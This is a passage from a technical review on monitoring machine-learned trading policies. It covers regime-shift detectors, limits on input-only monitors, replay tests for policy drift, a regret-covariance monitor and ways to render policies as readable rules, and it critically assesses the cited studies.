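No reading is more than 2.3 standard deviations below normal, so a rule that required a three-standard-deviation drop in a single day would not have triggered an alert. The last day on which C was zero also gives a rough date for the change, here between days 1 and 2.

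A CUSUM needs a normal level and a threshold but no description of the new regime. It can run on inputs, such as volatility, or on outcomes, as in the table, and this choice matters more than which of the three methods a firm uses.

### Why unchanged inputs cannot reveal a changed relation

Sanderink proves a limit on every monitor that uses only a model's inputs and scores. The proof is for a market that is equally likely to be in a regime where the model works or one where it is broken, with the same joint distribution of inputs in both.

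1. The model is fixed, so its scores, its stated confidence and any average of them depend only on the inputs. Every alarm rule therefore comes down to a set A of input readings that trigger it.
2. By assumption, a reading in A is equally probable in both regimes, whatever A contains.
3. The alarm therefore goes off as often when the model works as when it is broken. If it catches 80% of broken days, it also goes off on 80% of working days.
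4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken days with an alarm and the share of working days without one. Here it is (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%, and it would be 50% for any other alarm rate.

Such a detector does no better than a coin toss. Using several days of data doesn't help, because "inputs" in the proof can mean the whole input history. The limit therefore applies to a CUSUM or a change-point filter that runs on inputs alone, and to disagreement between two fixed models, since both models depend on the same inputs.

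If the inputs change slightly between regimes, the best possible balanced accuracy rises from 50% to (1 + δ) / 2, where δ is the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any input event. With δ = 0.1, the best possible monitor gets 55%.

Sanderink acknowledges that drift researchers already knew the core result. The condition is also stricter than it may appear, because a monitor that tracks correlations can catch separate inputs starting to move together even when each keeps its usual distribution. Real market breaks often disturb some input, but the firm can't rely on that.

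A monitor that uses outcomes is not subject to the limit, because concept drift changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes. High scores go with high returns in the working regime but not in the broken one, even if the scores and the returns each look normal on their own. The distinction between inputs and outcomes is less clear in market data than the proof suggests, since today's price is both an input to the next decision and the outcome of an earlier one. A monitor that matches today's price to the earlier decision is using it as an outcome and must wait until the price is known.

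### A test on a stock ranker

Sanderink's experiments use a model that ranks up to 100 US shares, all with some exposure to AI, by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The model is a set of decision trees trained on labelled past data, not an RL policy, and a fixed rule turns its ranking into positions. Sanderink tests it in a historical simulation from February 2016 to February 2025, retraining it each month on the data available at the time.

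The results use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a monitor gives a worse reading to a randomly chosen bad day than to a randomly chosen good one. Suppose the health readings are 0.8 and 0.5 on two good days and 0.6 and 0.2 on two bad ones. The bad day has the lower reading in three of the four good–bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does any monitor under the limit above.

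The full sample covers all nine years, including those Sanderink used to set the thresholds. The second sample is the final period, from January 2024 to February 2025, which Sanderink did not use to set them. It has 284 trading days, but because each outcome spans 20 days and overlaps with its neighbours, it carries about as much information as 14 independent observations.

| Monitor | AUROC, full sample | AUROC, final period |
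|---|---|---|
| Volatility rule based on the VIX | 0.449 | 0.504 |
| Average of the errors predicted for each share | 0.526 | 0.427 |
| Health index, mostly realised ranking quality | 0.721 | 0.750 |

A day counts as good if the latest ranking with a known 20-day outcome did better than random. The predicted errors come from a second model that estimates how wrong each share's rank will be. That model has some skill with individual shares, but averaging its estimates into one reading for the whole strategy gave almost no warning. The second row covers fewer days than the others, with only 84 in the final period.

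The health index's score of 0.721 overstates its usefulness. The index is largely a moving average of past ranking quality, and Sanderink scores it against the same slowly changing series. Realised quality alone scores 0.715 and 0.698, so the index's input-drift and model-disagreement terms add little. On the harder question of whether *today's* ranking will turn out badly, the index scores 0.523 and the average predicted error about 0.55 over the full sample. Neither is much use for deciding whether to trade today. The index shows that the model has been failing recently, which is useful only if failures persist.

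Breaks in ranking quality often last, and the paper's most useful result relies on this. Sanderink compares the ranking with returns over the first five days instead of waiting 20 days for each outcome, then smooths the result and runs a CUSUM on it. This monitor identified breaks with an AUROC of 0.796, against 0.714 for the slower moving average, with false-alarm rates of 9.9% and 8.6% respectively. Of 21 breaks in the development years with no unusual input drift beforehand, it caught 10 and missed 11, while the slower monitor caught 5. When both caught a break, the early monitor was typically 25 trading days ahead.

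It is less clear how well these breaks match the proof. Sanderink describes the ranker's failures in 2021 and 2024 as silent, with no trace in volatility. But in the paper's own panel, the average VIX was above the 95th percentile of its trailing year in both episodes. Some inputs probably did move, so a poor choice of input statistic may partly explain the weak result for predicted errors.

### What waiting costs

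Even the early monitor needs five days per outcome, and then enough outcomes to separate a break from noise. Sanderink estimates the wait for a modest loss of skill with this formula:

D = z²v(1 + φ) / (NΔ²(1 − φ))

N is the number of shares (about 86), Δ is the fall in rank correlation to detect (0.028), and z is the required number of standard errors (2). The variance term v is close to 1, and φ is the correlation between one day's ranking quality and the next (0.847). With these values, detecting the fall takes 722 trading days, or almost three years.

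Most of that wait comes from φ. If every day were independent, the wait would be 60 days. The factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) is about 12, so a year of overlapping 20-day outcomes contains about as much information as a month of independent ones. More shares would also shorten the wait, but the firm would need about 2,070 to detect the same fall in 30 days. With 86 shares, the smallest fall it could detect in 30 days is 0.137, about five times as large. The firm can therefore detect a collapse from early outcomes, but it will probably lose money in a slow decline before detecting it.

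A regime shift is easier to detect with an execution policy than with a ranker, because outcomes arrive in minutes or hours instead of 20 days and comparison with a simpler policy on the same orders removes much of the noise. Once the firm stops an execution policy, however, the policy produces no fills, so the firm has to estimate them in shadow mode to decide whether it has recovered. A ranker that isn't trading still produces rankings, which the firm can score against market returns.

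### What acting on the alarm cost

The simulated strategy buys the ten highest-ranked shares and bets against the ten lowest. Sanderink added a gate that closes every position when the rescaled health index is below 0.20. The gated version also takes smaller positions in volatile shares and in those with the highest predicted errors.

| | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, full sample | 2.730 | 1.877 |
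| Sharpe ratio, final period | 1.650 | 0.925 |
| Worst fall from a peak, March–July 2024 | 7.4% | 6.7% |

The firm would have given up almost a third of its Sharpe ratio over the full sample to reduce its worst crisis loss by 0.7 percentage points. That small reduction came from the changes in position size. With the gate alone, the worst loss stayed at 7.4%, and the Sharpe ratios were 1.928 and −0.322.

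The gate's hit rate explains much of this. The gate kept the strategy out of the market on 47.2% of days. The paper's 80% "bad-day precision" fits the days the strategy traded, about 80% of which were good, compared with 66% of all days. It can't describe the days the gate skipped, because only about a third of all days were bad. About half the skipped days must therefore have been good too.

In 2024 the ranking across all the shares was poor, but the 20 shares in the portfolio still made money. A gate tied to ranking quality gives up profit in such a period. Scaling positions smoothly with the index, rather than switching them on and off, cut the crisis loss by about 60%. But positions stayed small through the recovery, and the final-period Sharpe ratio was −0.34.

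The best argument for the gate is a comparison with volatility rules. Over eight hand-picked periods between 2018 and 2024, Sanderink judged the gate right in seven and a VIX rule right in five. The VIX rule would have stopped trading in 2019 and in both halves of 2023, when expected volatility was high by recent standards but the ranking worked. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the scoring is generous to the gate, which counts as correctly open in 2018 even though it kept the strategy out of the market on 62% of days that year.

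These results are weak evidence for any general estimate of what a gate costs. The final-period Sharpe ratios in the table are based on five complete months. The ranker failed its acceptance test, with a median rank correlation of 0.017 in the final period against a required 0.04. Sanderink also chose the list of AI shares knowing which companies later did well, which probably inflates every return in the table. Nobody has yet tested a gate that uses the early-outcome CUSUM, the better detector.

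### Four weeks of live alerts

Sanderink also logged the monitoring system during paper trading (trading without real money) in March and April 2026. On 13 March the population stability index for one volatility input was 1.93, far above the review level of 0.20. On 2 April a US tariff announcement hit the market. The ranking for the following week was badly wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.604 with returns, but the rescaled health index was 0.330 and had not fallen to its advisory level of 0.30.

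By 13 April the average included that outcome, and the index had fallen to 0.247. A separate rule, which combined input drift with poor recent rankings, cut positions to about 15% of normal size. The index never fell to 0.20, the level that closed all positions in the simulation. From 30 March to 20 April the paper portfolio lost 13.7%, although faulty trade records make that figure unreliable.

In this one episode, the input alarm came before the bad week and the outcome alarm came after it, as one would expect. But the input alarm can't have predicted a tariff announcement. Its reading had been far above the threshold for weeks, and a desk that responded to it in March might just as easily have missed a good month. The log also records four model versions in 29 days, one of which lasted a day because a bug had left two of its inputs blank.

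### The case for market-based detectors

Sanderink's limit applies when the inputs don't change, but many regime shifts do change them. An RL policy can use a detector's output as another input instead of stopping when the detector signals a shift.

The best evidence comes from Moret and Lillo's *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026). They trained a simulated market maker, a dealer that posts prices to buy and sell and earns the gap between them. In steady conditions, incoming orders were equally likely to be buys or sells. In the switching test, the chance of a buy jumped to a new value between 20% and 80% about every 60 orders, and the same policy lost an amount equal to 39% of its average profit in steady conditions. It kept buying from a stream of sellers, or selling to a stream of buyers, until it reached its inventory limit.

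Moret and Lillo then trained a second policy under switching conditions and gave it two estimates from a Bayesian change-point filter, the balance of buying and selling and the time since the last change. This policy averaged a 37% profit and rarely reached the limit. The detector therefore helped the policy adjust its quotes before losses built up, which a profit monitor can't do.

The paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter, because it tests the filter together with the second policy's other changes, which were different training and a measure of its own place in the queue. A heavier penalty on inventory reduced the first policy's losses without any detector. The simulated regimes also suit the filter, because they change abruptly and stay constant in between. The second policy's average profit fell by 6.1% when regimes varied in length, and by 15.8% when the direction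 of trading also tended to carry over from one regime to the next. Every simulated order was for one unit, so the results don't cover order size.

Simpler detectors may be enough for portfolios. Zhang sorts the market into four regimes using thresholds for volatility and illiquidity, and passes the regime label to the policy. The policy had the highest average Sharpe ratio across 20 simulated combinations of regime and trading cost. Compliance staff can check a volatility threshold in a minute, but an HMM is harder to check. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) investigates whether a policy can instead infer the hidden regime from the history of its signal, without a separate model of how regimes change. A policy that infers the regime within its own weights gives the firm no regime label to monitor.

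*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tests an RL agent on real market history. The agent was trained on 2023–2024 data and traded 21 US shares in a simulation of 2025. Some versions received features that a language model had extracted from news, and some received market-wide measures such as the VIX and credit spreads.

| Inputs added to prices | Sharpe ratio, January–June 2025 | Sharpe ratio, July–December 2025 |
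|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| News features | −0.411 | 1.001 |
| Market-wide measures | −0.007 | 1.099 |
| Both | −0.267 | 1.038 |

The first half of the year included the tariff shock, and the second was calmer. Yang concludes that the news features were valid but failed when the regime changed, while the market-wide measures acted as a "regime brake". The direction of the results fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak. Each figure averages five training runs, and in the first half the results varied more between runs than between versions, so none of the differences from the price-only agent was statistically significant. The news features were only weakly related to returns in the training data, and their predictive score was already slightly negative in a check on February 2025, before the main tariff shock. Holding an S&P 500 fund beat every version in the second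 half, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.756.

In Sanderink's results, adding HMM states to the model that predicts ranking errors made no material difference, because that model already had volatility and the VIX among its inputs. A firm whose policy receives those inputs should check that a regime detector helps before maintaining one.

A detector's errors matter more when it selects the rules as well as informing the policy. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, the HMM's regime also determines which set of thresholds applies to the portfolio. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) similarly notes that systems that switch between several policies depend on the quality of the switching signal. In the HMM example above, one 3% fall raised the probability of a crisis from 5% to 56%. If crossing 50% loosens a limit or brings in a different policy,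 a single day's return can change the firm's controls. It is safer to let the detector tighten limits automatically but allow only a person to loosen them.

Any test needs to include more than one regime, and many don't. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that most tests of trading systems built on language models cover six to twelve months of a single regime. One system's reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 came from three months in early 2024, when the shares it traded were rallying. Those months contained no regime shift, so a test over them couldn't show whether a detector would catch one.

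## How can a firm tell that the policy's own behaviour has changed?

A firm can run the approved policy and the current one on the same recorded situations and compare the orders. It can't distinguish policy drift from a change in the market using live orders alone, because both alter what the firm trades. If the firm can't rerun the policy, perhaps because a vendor hosts it, it has to infer any change from live decisions, which usually takes longer. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data or trading agents built on large language models (LLMs), and none comes from an RL policy trading real money.

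### Different orders inside the same limits

Suppose θ, the sensitivity to cost in the earlier toy rule, rises from 0.2 to 1.2, while the position limit stays at 1.5.

| Signal η | Cost c | Order with θ = 0.2 | Order with θ = 1.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | buy 0.9 | buy 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | buy 0.6 | sell 1.4 | −2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | buy 1.5 | buy 1.4 | −0.1 |
| −1.0 | −2.0 | sell 0.6 | buy 1.4 | +2.0 |

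In the second row, a purchase of 6,000 shares becomes a sale of 14,000. Both orders are below the limit of 15,000, so both pass a size check.

A changed reward can cause this even if the market data and trading code stay the same. If somebody multiplies the weight on cost in the toy rule's objective by six and retrains the policy, the best size becomes η − 1.2c.

Retraining with the same reward can also cause unintended changes in the policy's decisions. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on one batch of examples can alter its output in situations outside that batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses this effect under the name "churn". In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), an RL agent learning Atari games changed its preferred action in about 10% of all situations after a single training update. The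 paper suggests that most of this change may be unnecessary. Order sizing is very different from playing video games, but a monthly retraining involves many such updates, so even a small change in the training data may noticeably change the orders.

A vendor can change the policy without telling the firm. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, warn that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm validated may not be the one it is running. The version name may not reveal the update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on the same named version of GPT-4o in May and again in June 2026. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers an unannounced update, but this is a single case and did not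 involve trading.

Settings around the model also affect its trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied several hundred LLM agents that traded crypto futures at live prices, mostly without real money. Each step up on a user's five-level risk slider went with 0.425 times more leverage. The software also showed the agents a list of the three biggest risers, and they chose the third-ranked market 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Lengthening that list would change the trades even if the model stayed the same, so a replay test has to cover everything between the raw data and the final order.

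### Replay on a fixed library of situations

A replay test has four steps:

1. Save a library of situations, each with the inputs exactly as the policy received them, the holding, the limits and the settings.
2. Run the approved version on every situation and store its orders.
3. Run the current or proposed version on the same library.
4. Compare the orders case by case, and have somebody examine the largest differences.

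Each replayed case should use the recorded holding. If the replay calculates the holding from its own orders instead, one changed order in the morning gives the policy different inputs for the rest of the day, and the comparison no longer isolates the policy's behaviour. A separate replay of whole days can show how the differences add up.

If the library's situations are drawn at random from live trading, the firm can estimate how much change the library might miss. When 300 randomly drawn situations show no change, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such situations have changed, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Random sampling can miss rare situations, so the firm needs to add those deliberately. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a grid of 108 cases, which combines nine price moves between −6% and +6%, two headline conditions, two positions and three shares. On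 price moves alone, the three LLMs tested behaved differently: one never traded, another sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was losing money, and the third bought dips on a fresh position in up to 67% of cases. The study compares different models, but a firm could run the same kind of grid on its own policy before and after an update.

Test cases can also become less useful when the policy is updated. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most methods for finding an RL policy's weak spots produce cases tailored to that policy. The paper's method instead uses several policies to select solvable, varied and difficult cases, so that they remain useful for later versions.

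Firms need to test LLM agents with repeated runs, because the agents may give different answers to identical inputs. Suppose an agent buys in 50% of runs of one situation and an update raises that to 60%. With the 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power used earlier, the firm needs about 300 runs of each version to detect the change. The grid study ran each snapshot three times, which is enough to find the large differences above but not a change of 10 percentage points.

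The comparison should cover the orders themselves as well as their quality. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models and found no statistically significant difference in decision quality, but the stability of the models' choices differed sharply. Scoring only quality would have missed that difference.

The firm needs to save the policy's orders before it has to compare them with a new model's. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes LLM agents for institutional investors, notes that nobody can exactly reproduce a recommendation once the vendor has retired the model behind it. It suggests fixing the model version for each review cycle, rerunning a standard set of tests, and archiving the prompts, outputs and model identifiers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would also suspend an agent whenever its vendor releases a new version, until the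 agent has a new monitoring baseline and has passed validation. Its monitor compares the agent's written reasoning with a reference path, and a new model can make that path meaningless. Archived orders remain useful after a model change because they are kept for comparison with what the new model does.

Few researchers do any of this. Ren and colleagues checked studies of LLM trading agents for ten kinds of record and found replay on identical inputs least often.

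### How far apart are the old and new orders?

Different measures produce different results for the four situations in the table above. The average change is −0.15, or 1,500 shares, because the large changes in the second and fourth rows cancel out. A firm that reported only this figure would conclude that little had happened. The average absolute change is 1.15, or 11,500 shares. The direction changed in two of the four cases, and the largest change was 20,000 shares.

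Many RL policies output a probability distribution over actions, from which the system draws an order. The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (m₁ − m₂)²/2σ². Suppose retraining cuts the average order in some situation from 0.60 to 0.48, or by 1,200 shares. The divergence is 0.72 if σ is 0.1, but only 0.03 if σ is 0.5. KL divergence measures how easily an observer could distinguish the two policies by their orders, not how much the average order has changed.

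Zhang's training method penalises both kinds of distance, with one penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies and another on the squared change in the trades they make. The penalties are meant to keep each training update small, but a firm can use the same two measures to compare two finished versions of a policy.

A limit on order size can hide a change in the policy during replay, as it can in live trading. If the limit is 1.5 and the policy's raw output rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the order stays at 1.5 until somebody raises the limit, so the replay should record sizes both before and after applying the limit.

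### What ignoring the cost would lose

Between replay tests, the firm can monitor the policy by tracking how order size moves with cost. Aldridge and Krawciw build a monitor on this idea, using a result from *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026). The toy rule shows how the monitor works.

Suppose cost averages zero and today's cost is 1, one unit above its mean. A policy that ignored today's cost would trade η. By the earlier formula for scoring an order of size z, cz + (z − η)²/2θ, that order scores 1 × η + 0 = η. The rule with θ = 0.2 trades η − 0.2 instead and scores

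(η − 0.2) + 0.2² / (2 × 0.2) = η − 0.1

Lower scores are better, so ignoring the cost loses 0.1. That loss is half the product of the rise in cost (1) and the fall in size (0.2). The smaller order saves 0.2 in trading cost, but the penalty for departing from the signal offsets half of that saving.

If the cost is Δ above its mean, the size falls by θΔ and the loss is θΔ²/2. Averaged over many decisions, the loss is θ/2 times the variance of cost, which equals minus half the covariance between cost and size. This covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is negative because size falls when cost rises.

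Aldridge calls the average loss "regret", the usual term in machine learning. Regret measures how much the policy's objective depends on reacting to cost, so higher regret doesn't mean that the policy trades badly. With a cost variance of 1 and no limit, regret is 0.1 at θ = 0.2 and 0.6 at θ = 1.2.

### The general identity

The factor of one half holds only if size moves in a straight line with cost, which mathematicians call an affine rule. Position limits put a kink in the line. The general identity for a single decision is

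loss = −∫₀¹ Δ [π(ĉ + uΔ) − π(ĉ)] du

Here π(c) is the size the policy chooses at cost c, ĉ is a reference cost such as the recent average, and Δ is the actual cost minus ĉ. To calculate the loss, the firm moves the cost from ĉ to its actual level in small steps and records at each step how much the size has changed from π(ĉ). It averages those changes, multiplies the average by Δ and reverses the sign.

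With a signal of zero, θ = 1.2, a reference cost of 0 and an actual cost of 2, the rule would sell 2.4 if there were no limit. The limit caps the sale at 1.5, which the rule reaches 62.5% of the way along the path. The sale averages 1.03 over the whole path, so the loss is 2.06. Half the product of the changes in cost and size is 1.5, which is too low, and the full product is 3.0, which is too high.

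Aldridge's proof is short:

1. For any fixed size z, the policy's score is a straight line in cost with slope z. The best possible score at each cost is the lowest of all these lines.
2. The lowest of many straight lines can only bend downwards. Its slope, which is the size the policy chooses, therefore never rises as cost rises.
3. Adding up the slope between the reference cost and the actual cost gives the change in the best possible score. The gap between that score and the score of the unadjusted order is the loss.

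Because size can't rise with cost, the average movement along the path can't exceed the movement at its end. Regret therefore lies between zero and the negative of the full covariance. This holds even if the size jumps, as when a policy either buys a block or does nothing.

The identity assumes that each decision minimises an objective that is linear in cost, and that the rest of the objective stays fixed over the period measured. It also assumes that a best choice exists and that costs have finite averages. A learned policy may violate the first two assumptions. A neural network only approximates the best action, so its orders may not shrink each time cost rises. An execution policy may also treat a high cost now as a sign of high costs for the next hour, in which case the rest of its objective changes with cost.

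In Aldridge and Krawciw's check, the monitor raises a separate alarm if replay shows size moving the wrong way at any point along the path, though they acknowledge that this catches only some violations. When the assumptions fail, the covariance still describes how size moves with cost, but the firm can't read it as an exact loss.

### The test with a known change

Aldridge and Krawciw tested the monitor on 500 periods of synthetic data. Costs had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, signals had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the limit was 1.5. At period 300, θ rose from 0.2 to 1.2.

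The passive version of the monitor uses only the costs and order sizes from the last 20 periods and outputs minus half their covariance. The replay version reruns each of those 20 decisions at 16 costs between the average and the actual one, holding the signal fixed. Either version raises an alarm if its reading is more than four standard deviations above its average in an early calibration period.

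| | Replay | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading before the change | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| Average reading after the change | 0.502 | 0.413 |
| Alarm level | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Delay in the main run | 7 periods | 55 periods |
| Average delay over 30 runs | 5.5 periods | 16.3 periods |

Replay is faster because it compares each decision with what the same policy would have done at other costs, so variation in the signal cancels out. The passive version has to average out that variation, so its alarm level is higher. Even after the change, its average reading was below the alarm level, and it raised an alarm only when chance pushed the reading up. The 55-period delay was unlucky, since the average delay over 30 runs was shorter.

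A firm with replay access could detect the change in fewer than seven periods. In the first period after the change, 19 of the 20 decisions in the window still come from the old policy. If the firm had run the current policy on a fixed library in period 300, it would have seen the difference immediately. The replay version of the monitor is better for summarising one kind of change, in the units of the policy's own objective, than for giving the earliest alarm.

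Vendors may not allow either kind of replay. Aldridge and Krawciw want contracts to guarantee that a client can rerun the vendor's decision stage with altered costs, and they want clients to log the vendor's model version for every decision. Such rights are not yet routine. The client wouldn't need the model's weights to rerun the decision stage. It can always replay any part of the system it built itself.

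### How many alarms are false?

The paper's appendix varies the window length, the size of the change and the alarm level, with 30 runs of each of the 27 combinations. The replay version raised an alarm after the change in all 810 runs and the passive version in 99.9% of them. These detection rates are less impressive than the delays, because each monitor had 200 periods in which to raise an alarm, so some could have come by chance.

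With a 20-period window and θ rising to 1.2, the alarm level had these effects:

| Alarm level above the calibration average | Replay delay | Passive delay | Periods with a false replay alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 4.3 | 12.5 | 2.33% |
| 4 standard deviations | 5.5 | 16.3 | 0.97% |
| 5 standard deviations | 8.3 | 25.3 | 0.27% |

If each period is a trading day, the middle row amounts to about two and a half days of false alarms a year. Because the windows overlap, those days would often cluster. Readings four standard deviations above average occurred about once in 100 periods, while a normal distribution would produce them about once in 30,000. One likely reason is that the calibration period contains only nine windows' worth of separate data, too little to estimate a standard deviation well. The appendix gives no matching false-alarm rates for the passive version,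 so the delays it compares may come with different false-alarm rates.

The paper also doesn't compare the monitor with the simplest alternative, counting how often the limit binds. In this set-up the limit binds in about 0.5% of periods before the change and 25% afterwards. An alarm that goes off when the limit binds twice within 20 periods would come about seven periods after the change on average, much faster than the passive monitor and nearly as fast as replay. It would need no access to the policy and would be on in about 0.5% of normal periods. The count works so well because the simulated change is large enough to push orders into the limit. It would miss a change that kept orders well within the limit.

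### What the synthetic test cannot show

The smallest change in the tests was a fourfold rise in θ, from 0.2 to 0.8. The replay version took 10.6 periods on average to detect it, and the passive version took 30.9. In the earlier example, a monthly retraining raised θ from 0.20 to 0.26. That would lift regret from 0.10 to 0.13, far below the alarm level of 0.251, so the monitor would probably miss it. A fixed library would show the smaller orders immediately.

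Every simulated change was also abrupt and permanent. Aldridge and Krawciw did not test gradual or intermittent drift, or a change in how much the costs vary. A change in cost variance would make the monitor report policy drift when only the market had changed. If the standard deviation of cost doubles, its variance quadruples, and the regret of an unchanged policy with θ = 0.2 rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of cost removes most of this problem. In the toy rule, this ratio is −θ as long as the limit rarely binds.

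Real costs are not independent from one period to the next. A large order can also raise its own cost, which links cost and size even if the policy never reacts to cost. The simulation has no such effect. It also can't show how often a real retraining changes only the response to cost. If a policy instead doubled its response to the signal, the cost–size covariance would barely change until orders began to reach the limit.

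### Why the alarm needs two sides

A policy can also become less sensitive to cost. It might then keep buying at full size as trading becomes expensive, and its regret would fall. An alarm triggered only by high readings would not go off. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a two-sided alarm for this reason. They cite simulations in which RL traders learn to under-react to information, a form of collusion without any agreement.

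The settings in their test wouldn't detect a fall in the reading. The replay reading averaged 0.107 before the change, and the alarm level implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.036. Four standard deviations below the average is about −0.04, but regret can't be negative. A policy that stopped reacting to cost altogether would have a reading of zero and never trigger the alarm. The firm could use a smaller multiple for the lower limit, or a longer window to reduce the noise. Replaying a fixed set of costs is simpler, because a drop in sensitivity then shows up directly in the orders.

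### Comparing observed with expected behaviour

The covariance monitor follows one relationship. Another approach is to follow how often the policy takes each kind of action. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose an indicator that compares the observed shares with the shares that the firm expects:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

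D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, the firm averages the observed and expected distributions, finds the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two. M₂ is 1 if the distributions match and 0 if they have no actions in common. If a policy normally splits its orders evenly between patient limit orders and immediate ones, and the split moves to 80–20, D is 0.051 and M₂ is 0.93. Unlike the population stability index, D stays finite if an action disappears.

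The three researchers, from Santander's AI lab, tested the indicator, M₂, on simulated agents with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In half of the 200 runs, behaviour drifted in two stages. For the first 70 steps the agents changed only their mix of permitted actions, and after that the prohibited action became more common. A second monitor tracked only the prohibited action. With false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift for both monitors, M₂ raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the prohibited action became frequent enough to count as a violation, compared with 12 steps for the second monitor.

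Most of that lead comes from the design of the test, which made drift appear first in permitted actions, where a monitor of prohibited actions can't detect it. Both monitors eventually caught every case of drift. The result is still relevant to trading, because a policy may change its mix of permitted orders well before it places one that breaks a limit. But the simulation can't show how often that happens, and its agents were simple formulas that did no trading.

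M₂ also misses any change that leaves the frequencies unchanged, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the toy rule flips from η − 0.2c to η + 0.2c, so that the policy buys more when buying is expensive. Costs are equally likely to be positive or negative, so each order size remains as common as before and M₂ stays at about 1. Replay along the cost path would catch the flip at once, because order size would rise with cost rather than fall. If the policy doubled its response to the signal, M₂ would fall but the covariance would barely change, so the two measures detect different faults.

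A volatile week can change M₂ on live data even if the policy is frozen. Calculating M₂ from replayed orders on a fixed library removes that ambiguity, although comparing the same orders case by case gives more information.

### Fingerprints and action traces

*SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks successive versions of trading programs written by LLMs. Each program comes with a structured description of its strategy, covering the entry rule, the exit rule and parameters such as the stop-loss. The benchmark first standardises the description's spacing and order, so that harmless edits don't affect the result. It then calculates a fingerprint of the description with a hash function, which gives a different result if even one character changes. A new version fails immediately if its fingerprint differs from the original.

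The fingerprint covers the description and not the program's code, so an LLM can repair the code without triggering an alarm, but the code can also stop matching the description without triggering one. The benchmark therefore runs each version on a few artificial price histories of 50 periods and compares the sequences of signals, positions and actions. The score is the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. A score below 0.05 passes, one from 0.05 to 0.15 produces a warning, and anything higher counts as suspicious. For example, two changed periods out of 50 give a score of 0.04, which passes, while eight give 0.16, which counts as suspicious.

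Some changes are legitimate repairs. In one example, the first version bought in period 5, before it had enough data to calculate its indicator, and the repaired version waited until period 20. In an example of an unapproved change, the new version added a filter and produced half as many buy signals. Edit distance alone doesn't distinguish repairs from unapproved changes, so Cao and colleagues leave unclear cases to human reviewers. Their main results measure how well 17 LLMs write and repair trading programs, so they give little evidence of how often these checks catch real drift.

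The method needs adapting before it can cover order size. Edit distance counts a substitution as one change whether the order size changes by 100 shares or 100,000. If the sequence records exact sizes, almost any retraining will alter nearly every entry and push the distance towards 1. The firm could group sizes into bands or ignore differences below a set number of shares, but the average absolute change in order size is easier to interpret.

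A fingerprint of a learned policy's weights shows whether the file in production is the one the firm approved. It cannot measure how much the behaviour has changed, because every retraining changes the fingerprint. With a hosted model, the firm has no file to fingerprint, so the closest substitute is to replay a few dozen fixed cases every day, with enough repeated runs to distinguish an update from the model's ordinary randomness.

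## How can a learned policy be written out as rules that people can check?

A firm can fit a small, readable model to the orders a trained policy produces, or train a policy that people can read from the start. It can also leave the policy as it is and estimate how much each input contributed to a single order. Fitted rules help risk and compliance staff only if the rules closely reproduce the policy's orders, including the large and rare ones, so the firm needs to test the rules separately. Little of the evidence comes from trading. Two studies turn trading policies into rules using historical data, and most of the rest of the evidence comes from video games and simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole.

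### Three ways to make a policy readable

The first method is to fit surrogate rules, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as a readable substitute for an opaque policy. The surrogate can explain the original policy while that policy keeps trading, in which case an error in the surrogate misleads staff about what the policy does. It can also replace the original policy, which lets staff read the rules that make the trades, but an error may then lose money.

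Training a readable policy from the start avoids having to copy a neural network into a tree. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares SYMPOL on control tasks with trees fitted to an already trained neural network. The argument for SYMPOL is that people read the same tree that training optimised, so no information is lost in a conversion.

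A policy can also be partly readable. *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) includes an option-hedging policy whose network outputs a range of acceptable positions instead of a single one. If the range is 4,000 to 5,000 shares and the desk holds 5,600, a simple rule gives a sale of 600. Staff can check that step by hand, although a network still chooses the range. *ARTEMIS* (2026) adds a layer to a market model to express what the model has learned as formulas built from simple pieces such as moving averages and ratios.

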